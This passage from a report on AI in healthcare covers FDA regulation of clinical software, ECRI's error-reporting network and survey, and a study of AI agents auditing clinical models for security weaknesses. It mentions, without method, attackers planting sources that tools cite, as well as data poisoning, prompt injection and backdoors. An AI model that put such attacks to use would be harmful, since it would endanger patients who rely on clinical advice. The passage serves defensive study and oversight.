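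Software that reads scans or is used for time-critical decisions is still regulated as a device, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. An agent that places orders by itself would probably fail the third condition. A program that renews prescriptions directly for patients would probably fail it too, because the exclusion covers only advice to health professionals.

The exclusion assumes that a doctor who can check the advice will do so. The experiments described earlier give reason to doubt this, especially if an attacker has planted the source the tool cites.

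### Reporting errors to ECRI

ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, partly fills this gap. In August 2026 it opened its Problem Reporting Network to errors by AI tools (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Health professionals can report a suspected error for free and in confidence, whether or not it reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators about serious hazards.

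The scheme covers AI tools whether or not the FDA regulates them, and it accepts reports of near misses. It could also help ECRI connect events that look like isolated mistakes. If ten hospitals each report one strange antibiotic recommendation from the same product, ECRI might recognise a problem that none of them could see alone.

But reporting is voluntary, and people can report only what they notice. In an ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Another 35% weren't sure whether they had. Nine percent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to show how common such errors are, but since so many respondents were unsure whether they had seen one, many errors would probably never be reported to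 ECRI.

### AI agents as security auditors

Hospitals could also look for weaknesses before anyone exploits them, but few employ people who know how to attack a model. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, June 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work. Each agent received a model file, patient data and written instructions for four tests. It had to write the code, run the tests and combine the results into a security score.

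The tests checked how much small changes to the input reduced a model's accuracy, whether its outputs revealed which patients were in its training data, whether its stated probabilities were realistic, and how much a patient's data had to change before the prediction flipped. The six models predicted either breast cancer or death in intensive care, and each agent audited each model three times.

| Agent | Audits completed correctly | Total cost |
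|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

Claude took about 25 minutes to audit all six models. GPT-4o failed seven times, and in five of those failures it stopped before writing a report. In another, it got all four test results right but combined them wrongly, giving the audited model a score of 35 instead of 57.

At that price, a hospital could repeat the tests after every update. However, Eniolade gave the agents a step-by-step outline of each attack, so the study shows that they can carry out a known audit, not that they can discover a new weakness. The six models were simple statistical classifiers, not language models. The four tests didn't cover data poisoning or prompt injection, so a model could score well on all of them and still contain a backdoor.

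The method also requires the model file, which suppliers of commercial language models rarely provide. A hospital could still have an auditing agent question such a model through its normal interface, but that agent, like any other, would need its own restricted account.
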